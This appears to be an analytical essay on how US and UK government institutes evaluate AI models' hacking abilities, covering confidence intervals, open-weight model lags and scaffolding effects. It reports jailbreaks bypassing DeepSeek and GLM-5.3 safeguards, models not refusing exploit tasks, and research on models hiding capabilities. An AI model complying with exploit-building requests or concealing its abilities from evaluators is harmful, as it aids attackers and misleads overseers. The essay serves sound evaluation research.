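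A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, but the change in its chance of success depends on how hard the task is. The same gain takes a model from 50% to 91% on one task, from 10% to 53% on a harder one, and from 1% to 9% on one that is harder still. This matters for low-risk findings because a model 400 points behind the leader may still succeed most of the time. If the leader solves a task 99% of the time, the weaker model solves it about 91% of the time.

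The scale lets CAISI compare models that took different tests and estimate missing scores. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on only part of CTF-Archive, its set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, and used the scale to estimate a score of 32% on the full set. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's hacking ability, and that a task that is harder for one model is harder for all of them. CAISI's results don't fit this assumption perfectly. Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57% to 41%) but lower on CTF-Archive (66% to 71%).

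Kimi K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error. The margin can't show how the model would have done on other kinds of hacking, because the score includes no tests of them. If Kimi K3 is much better at attacking websites than at attacking browsers, its rating is too low.

### What zero out of 41 leaves open

Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of 41 flaws, but a model that succeeds occasionally can also fail 41 times in a row. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 41 failures is (1 − *p*)⁴¹, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 7%. Statisticians call this 7% a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of no successes would be less than 5%.

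A shortcut for calculating this bound is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 7.3% here. To lower the bound to 1%, evaluators would need 299 failures and no successes.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars gives a margin of zero when a model gets everything wrong, as if the testers had proved that it could never succeed. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), which works well for large samples. In their simulations, the formula produced intervals that were too narrow even with 100 questions.

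The 7% bound also depends on the 41 flaws being a random sample of those an attacker might use, which they aren't. All of them are in V8, which Lee and Brumley chose partly because it is so well defended. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. A model that never succeeds against V8 could succeed far more often against the neglected software on a small company's server, and these 41 results can't rule that out.

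NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the evaluators might have happened to pick easy or hard questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test without the evidence showing that they differ on the wider population. A low-risk finding also has to hold for real targets, which may not resemble the test questions.

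Repeating the same tasks helps less than it seems to. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at each of AISI's eight expert tasks. If the 40 failures are independent, the upper bound on its success rate is 7%. But if a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, the attempts provide only about eight independent results, and the bound is 31%. The correct bound probably lies between these two figures.

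### What one success in ten leaves open

One complete attack in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can complete The Last Ones, but provides very little information about how often it would. The four methods below each give a 95% interval for the true success rate.

| Method | Interval for 1 success in 10 |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | −9% to 29% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.3% to 45% |
| Wilson | 2% to 40% |
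| Bayesian, treating all rates as equally likely beforehand | 2% to 41% |

The standard formula gives an interval that includes negative success rates, which are impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests and consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide. But all three methods put the success rate anywhere from near zero to about 40%.

The evaluators could easily have missed the success. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, there was a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail. With five attempts, as AISI gave some earlier models, the chance would have been 59%. The conclusion that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself rests on that one successful attempt. Without it, AISI and CAISI might have published a much more reassuring finding.

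Small numbers of runs also make comparisons less reliable. Two leading models completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model with six successes, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still appear in about 6% of such comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. For the model with seven successes, the figure is 2%. The difference is probably real, and Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps on average. But the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the range in three of ten attempts and the later one in six, and a gap at least that large would appear in 37% of comparisons between equally good models.

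An attacker who loses little from a failed attempt doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 5 attempts | Within 20 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | more than 99.9% |

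At a success rate of 10%, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the highest rate consistent with zero successes in 41 attempts, the chance would be 77%. The AI Security Institute estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so twenty runs of a model with similar prices would cost $920.

The table overstates the danger if attempts tend to fail together. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 10%, but twenty attempts on one randomly chosen network have only a 49% chance of at least one success. An attacker can get around this by trying many different networks. The simulated networks have no defenders, but on a real network, a defender who notices the first failed attempt may block the rest.

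### When to stop testing

Detecting rare successes takes many attempts, and long attempts are expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that ends repeated testing once the results are precise enough. It tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate given the results so far. By default, it stops when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. It can also stop when the interval is no longer shrinking noticeably, since more attempts would add little.

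Stopping early is riskiest for a model that seldom succeeds. A run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, and optstop could end the test just before a success that would have changed the finding. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, so the actual interval must be less than one percentage point wide.

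*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested this safeguard on 2,000 simulated attempts with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The early estimate was too high, but it could also have been too low. At a success rate of 0.65%, 120 independent attempts have about a 46% chance of producing no successes, while 910 have about a 0.3% chance.

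By default, the released tool's safeguard switches on only when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, whereas Pilditch's simulation used a threshold of 10%. With the default, an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the safeguard, so the tool could stop at 120 attempts. Evaluators looking for rare successes can raise the threshold.

Pilditch also ran optstop alongside real tests, where it would have cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% with little change in the scores. Those tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, science and writing, not hacking, and the lowest success rate was about 5%, too high to activate the safeguard. Pilditch warns that the tool's intervals may be too narrow when the true rate is close to zero, the range that matters for a low-risk finding. For ten attempts at a cyber range, optstop would make little difference, because ten results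 are too few to produce an interval five points wide.

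## What government evaluators have concluded, from o1 to Kimi K3

The British and American institutes first tested models together in late 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of the findings they have published since then are that a model hacks about as well as another model, or that it is a number of months behind the best ones. How reassuring such a finding is depends on which model was used for comparison and how soon a better one comes out.

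### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their joint report on o1 in December 2024. (US AISI later became CAISI.) Each institute ran its own tests on o1 and, for comparison, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and gave each model ten attempts at each one. o1 solved 18 of the 40 at least once, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14. o1 solved every challenge the comparison models solved, plus three cryptography challenges they didn't. But no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

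The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90%. At the apprentice level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 46%. The report lists o1's apprentice score as 46% in the summary and 36% in the results section, with no explanation. There were only 13 apprentice tasks, so the difference is about one task.

UK AISI concluded that in finding and exploiting security flaws, o1 "performs within margin of error of the best existing reference models evaluated." Some of those models had been public for months, so a reader could easily have inferred that o1 added little risk. UK AISI and its US counterpart warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was safe. They had tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using its tools, and had limited time to work around this. Only two of the British tasks were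 at expert level, and none required the skills of state hackers. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

The scores also didn't reflect the ability to tell users when a technique might set off a network's alarms and how to avoid that. The earlier o1-preview model could do this in separate testing, and UK AISI thought o1 probably could too.

Later models quickly became too capable for these tests. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

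### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption." The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

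CAISI published the hacking scores again that December, adding Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench, the other benchmark in the comparison, is built from publicly catalogued software flaws.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 74% |
| Opus 4 | 67% | 47% |
| gpt-oss (American, open-weight) | 42% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27% | 17% |

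On both benchmarks, DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by about 30 points and gpt-oss by much less. The comparison with gpt-oss is better for judging how much risk V3.1 added, because attackers could download either model. By that standard, V3.1's lower scores were reassuring.

DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

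CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1", especially in hacking. The two models' tie on Cybench fits that description, but on CVE-Bench Kimi K2 Thinking solved over a third more tasks than V3.1 and also beat gpt-oss. CAISI noted that the model improved on the previous best open-weight models, but put more emphasis on the fact that it trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4. Security teams needed to know both facts, because the best downloadable model had become better at exploiting known flaws.

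### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, and found that its capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". The estimate averages five equally weighted subjects, including mathematics and natural sciences, so it isn't specifically about hacking. Hacking is one of the five, and CAISI measured it with a single benchmark, CTF-Archive, on which V4 Pro's estimated score was 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

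The AI Security Institute tested V4 Pro only on hacking. On narrow tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even at release. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind in general ability.

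So the same model was two months, five months, more than seven months or eight months behind, depending on the tests. DeepSeek's figure is the least trustworthy because the company chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some private tests, which are harder for developers to train for.

### Two institutes on GLM-5.2

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

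| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6, a model four months older, is approximate. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on CTF-Archive, seven points more than GLM-5.2, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

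AISI agreed with CAISI about narrow tasks, finding GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. On cyber ranges, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. This is consistent with CAISI's findings, because CAISI's assessment didn't include a cyber range and so couldn't have detected a weakness that appears only in long attacks. AISI treated its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results, since it has many narrow tasks and few ranges.

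AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run than Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2, an advantage that success rates don't measure.

In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it didn't refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks. It would probably not have refused a hacker who asked it to build an exploit without mentioning a crime.

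CAISI finished this assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. On July 16, Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, which is better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. CAISI and AISI called their results preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

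The institutes compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the ExploitBench scores, including 76.2% for the American models, and reports that GLM-5.2 built no complete exploits either.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of flags captured | 32% | 24% | 76% |
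| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | None | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The tests produced no evidence that refusals would offset the risk from the ability it did have.

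Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models in the comparison are unnamed. This matters because the size of the gap depends largely on which models are compared. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview had the top ExploitBench score, 57%, and GLM-5.2 trailed it by 36 points. Two weeks later, the leaders averaged 76%, and Kimi K3 trailed them by 44 points even though it was stronger than GLM-5.2. If the institutes had compared Kimi K3 with Opus 4.8, which was already public, the gap would have been about six points. That figure is rough because it combines scores from two documents, and GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between them.

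The institutes wrote several times that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models. In the last section of the same document, they wrote that it is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They added that real networks differ from The Last Ones, which has no active defenders and doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alarms.

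The results support both statements, but the statements matter to different people. An official can use the comparison to judge whether Chinese developers have caught up with American ones. The owner of a small firm with a badly defended network gains nothing from knowing that even better hacking models exist. Yet the comparison comes first in the list of key findings, and the statement about small networks isn't on the list. The headlines also focused on the comparison. Shen's put Kimi K3 "well behind" its American rivals and The Decoder's had it trailing "by a wide margin", although The Decoder's article quoted the warning about small networks.

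The institutes also observed that completing The Last Ones was no longer limited to a small set of models. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model on their published list of models that had completed it.

CAISI's page is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" but doesn't list what changed. The main results seem to have stayed the same. Shen reported the same ExploitBench scores on July 24, and a TechInformed account from before the update gave the same figures for The Last Ones. The updated page still describes the weights as due for release by July 27, so the update can't have been a thorough revision.

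The Decoder offered a possible reason Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than its general abilities would suggest. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. This explanation rests on an allegation, and the test results don't confirm it. If it's right, the low scores came from a gap in the training data that a developer could fill.

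### What came after Kimi K3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports its main conclusions, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and that it lagged leading American systems by around four months. CAISI had said much the same about GLM-5.2.

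But GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, which neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had managed. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it did so in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410, too small a difference to show that it was better. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the danger of misuse, but anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well on this test.

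GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak too. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic post that presented these tests.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical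 set, so the leading closed models were still well ahead.

### How long a reassuring comparison lasts

Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. If an open-weight model released in June hacks about as well as the best closed model of that February, its lag is four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and calculated a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI did.

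| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking, internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
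| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summed up its 2026 results as a lag of 4 to 7 months and concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since it comes from two models and V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the range. The lag for a single model also varies between tests by about as much as the reported change from 2025 to 2026. A lag of 4 to 8 months fits most of the table, and no evaluator found a lag as long as a year.

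The lag gives a rough estimate of how long a capability stays limited to closed models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model should have matched it between August and November. AISI had cautioned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, at the early end of the expected period. It may not have caught up in other kinds of hacking, and Barry's longer estimate suggests that it hadn't on a broader set of tests.

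A finding about the best open-weight model goes out of date even sooner. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Each was the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each led for about a month. In July, a security team could have read that the best two open-weight models had failed to build any complete exploits on ExploitBench. That was still true of those two models in September, but by then attackers had a better open-weight model to use.

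Even a finding about a specific open-weight model can go out of date, because other people can train the model further. Z.ai wrote in its description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. This training more than doubled its scores on exploitation benchmarks, and Z.ai said that the hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. CAISI had correctly measured GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, but anyone able to give that model similar training could have produced much of GLM-5.3's ability. Few criminals have the money or expertise to do that, but some governments do.

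## Prompts, tools and scaffolding

Better prompts, tools or scaffolding can raise a model's hacking scores without retraining. An evaluator with a poor setup may therefore underestimate what the model could do for a well-equipped attacker.

### The parts of a setup

| Part | What the evaluator has to decide |
|---|---|
| Instructions | How much to tell the agent about the task and how to approach it |
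| Tools | Which programs the agent can use, and how long each command may run |
| Memory | What the agent keeps when the record of its work gets too long |
| Submissions | How many answers the agent may hand in |
| Sampling settings | How random the model's output is, and how much it reasons before acting |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to train the model further for the job |

Memory matters most in long attacks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. The scaffold normally sends the model a full record of what it has done, and after enough steps that record no longer fits. Many scaffolds then replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a password the agent had found, the agent has to find it again.

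The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (July 2025) describes hacking tests that institutes from several countries ran on two open-weight models. One model performed worse as the temperature rose, and the other hardly changed. An evaluator who uses one temperature for every model may therefore lower some models' scores.

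Fine-tuning takes the most work, and some evaluators consider it essential. METR (2024) asked for at least basic fine-tuning, along with the best available scaffold and tools. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) tried to recover abilities from models made to hide them. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked for one type of model. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

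### One agent, step by step

In the 2024 tests of o1, a British task could begin with two short sentences that told the agent the flag was hidden at a certain web address and asked if it could find it. US AISI and UK AISI ran the agent in the usual loop, in which the scaffold had to extract each command from the model's reply before running it on an isolated machine.

The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and Ghidra, a program that helps people read software without its source code. One more tool let the agent submit its answer, which ended most tasks.

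Suppose a model has the skill to find the flag. It downloads the page, sees a login form and decides to try a long list of common passwords. It could still fail in several ways:

- It writes the command in a slightly different format from the one the scaffold expects, so nothing runs.
- The password search needs four minutes, but the scaffold stops every command after three, as the American one did.
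- The search succeeds, but the output is thousands of lines long and the scaffold cuts off the part with the right password.
- The agent logs in and submits something that looks like the flag. It's a decoy, and the agent gets only one submission.

The evaluator would record a failure each time. A resourceful model might get around some of these problems, but an attacker who saw them would fix the scaffold.

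The early version of o1 had the formatting problem and also had trouble calling its tools. The institutes noticed this on a separate set of practice tasks, so they rewrote prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some faults remained when they ran the full tests, so they made more repairs using the practice tasks and ran everything again. They still wrote that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. The British institute tried only one type of agent, although it knew of others that might have drawn out more of the model's ability. The error bars on o1's scores don't include any of this uncertainty.

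Bugs in the test environment can lower a model's score. In the international exercise, the two models ran into bugs in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but UK AISI acknowledged that the bugs may have lowered their scores.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks. To find out, someone has to read what the agent did. For o1, experts at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute do this.

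### AISI's protocol

AISI set out its own approach in July 2025, after two months of standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods often don't carry over from one model or task to another. The protocol is a checklist. In rough working order, it tells researchers to:

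1. Measure a baseline, so that they can tell whether a change to the setup helps.
2. Settle on a specific type of analysis.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Keep the test tasks from leaking into the work of improving the agent, and allow for differences between practice tasks and test tasks.
5. Find and fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
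6. Report the results in a standard format, including changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The fourth item guards against tuning a scaffold to the test. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each task whichever prompt is used. The best of the 20 prompts will score about 44% on average, through luck alone. If the researcher then runs that prompt on 40 new tasks, its expected score is 30%.

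An inflated score can undermine a low-risk finding that relies on comparing models. If evaluators tune a scaffold to the test tasks while working with one model and then use it on another, the first model's score will be inflated and the second will look further behind than it is.

UK AISI also wants the setup to reflect how well a given attacker could write prompts, judge the model's answers and pay for computing power. A well-funded group, for example, could run several copies of a model that criticise each other's work, or generate many answers and keep the best. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

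### How far hacking scores move

The clearest measurements come from running the same model in different scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues ran a mid-range model, alias2-mini, on 33 of the Cybench challenges in five scaffolds. It solved 7 in the worst scaffold, 10 in two others and 15 in the best two. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which developed the model.

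Part of that gap arose because the worst scaffold stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns. Luck probably played a part too, since each scaffold tried each challenge only once. But one of the weaker scaffolds solved two challenges that neither of the two best scaffolds had solved, taking under four minutes on each. When four scaffolds worked in parallel and shared what they found, they solved 19 challenges.

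*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with better-known models. The benchmark gives an agent a real program and asks for an input that makes the program run a particular piece of its code, one of the skills involved in finding new flaws. The agent can check how close each input came. The table shows how many of about 60 tasks each model solved, with one attempt per task. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models, and Terminus 2 is a general-purpose scaffold.

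| Model | Claude Code | Developer's own scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | Not tested | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% | Not tested | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30% | 13% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | Not tested | 2% |

GLM-5.2 was four times as successful in Claude Code as in Terminus 2, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Kimi K2.6 did twice as well in Claude Code as in its developer's scaffold. Kimi K2.6 solved fewer tasks in Terminus 2 than in its developer's scaffold, even though it typically made about 240 tool calls per task in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in its developer's scaffold.

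Smaller changes to the setup also affected the results. GLM-5.1 solved 25% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest. Removing the tool that reports progress cut the average for seven models in Claude Code from 36% to 19%.

Other researchers have found that prompts, tools and scaffolds have little effect. In the international exercise, changing a single tool or prompt did not significantly change the two models' success on hacking tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

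Programming results can vary widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 46% on one public leaderboard in a specialised programming scaffold and 12% in a general one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 34% to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across scaffolds, but only 73% to 78% for the later Opus 4 and 4.5. Better models may depend less on their scaffolds, or there may be less room to improve near the top of the scale. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (March 2026) found that results for other safety properties also depend on the test's format, though it didn't test hacking.

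Changing the scaffold can therefore make almost no difference or a fourfold one, and nobody has a good way to predict which. The *SWE-Test* results are the most relevant to recent findings because they cover GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both governments tested. They show that a model can have much more ability than one reasonable-looking scaffold brings out. The institutes used other scaffolds and tasks, so the results don't show that the governments' scores were too low.

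### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

An evaluator can put every model in the same scaffold or look for the one that suits each model best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends comparing models in a single fixed scaffold, because otherwise a higher score might reflect a better scaffold rather than a better model. A common scaffold is therefore the natural choice for a claim that one model is four months behind another.

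But using the same scaffold for every model doesn't make a comparison neutral. In *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.2 scored higher than V4 Pro in Claude Code and lower in Terminus 2. With so few tasks, either gap could be chance, but an evaluator who used only one of the scaffolds would have seen no sign that the ranking was in doubt. In discussing o1, US AISI and UK AISI also warned that a scaffold may suit some models better than others for reasons unrelated to their underlying ability.

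To claim that a model can't carry out an attack, evaluators need to test it with the best scaffold they can find, because attackers are free to use whatever works best. Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that V4 Pro on its own did little to advance what open-weight models could do in a set of penetration tests, but did a good deal when combined with GLM-5.1. Attackers can also keep improving their scaffolds. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) points out that hackers can tell whether an attack succeeded. If a change to the scaffold gets them into a system, they know it worked and can build on it.

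CAISI's approach to GLM-5.2 fell in between. For most agent tests, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's free testing software, with Z.ai's recommended settings for the model. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had installed the model correctly. For mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. For ExploitBench, however, CAISI tuned the scaffold to resemble the benchmark's public version, which makes scores easier to compare but may understate what GLM-5.2 can do.

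These steps rule out a botched installation, but they aren't a search for the most GLM-5.2 can do. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks this is probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

Evaluators could avoid the dilemma by publishing two scores, one from a common scaffold to compare models and one from the best setup they found to judge risk. Finding the best setup takes time and skill. Outsiders could help, and AISI offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds in November 2024. The developer's own scaffold is an obvious one to try first, but the Kimi K2.6 result suggests that evaluators should try others too.

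### The objection about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has acknowledged that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it didn't use special elicitation, but it didn't explain how it knew the effect was slight.

Some practitioners argued online that the error was larger. In their view, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have quirks and each needs a setup designed for it. Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it may have reached the limit before showing its full ability. GLM-5.2 gets worse as its context fills up, so a scaffold with better compaction should help it. With the right setup, they say, GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.6 at security research and Kimi K3 is better than Opus 4.8.

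The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and much of it is personal experience. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) offers the most concrete support. It tested models on ten scenarios based on real vulnerabilities that hadn't been made public, including one that involved taking over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, though worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The results were published in April, before GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 came out. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Opus on harder bug-finding tasks and that a good scaffold closed most of the gap. This supports the general point about scaffolds, but the model that stood out was again GLM-5.1.

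The claim about Kimi K3's token use is only half right, at least for programming. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used at least 3.5 million in all three scaffolds. A different scaffold might therefore have let Kimi K3 do more within its token budget, but the model doesn't use unusually many tokens.

Irregular provided a better check by running its own copies of both models on three sets of tests. Atomic Tasks are limited technical exercises, CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks, and FrontierCyber involves open-ended research into flaws in real targets.

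Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was in a similar range to Opus 4.6's, but that it was less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, where Opus 4.6 did better. AISI had found much the same weakness in long attacks.

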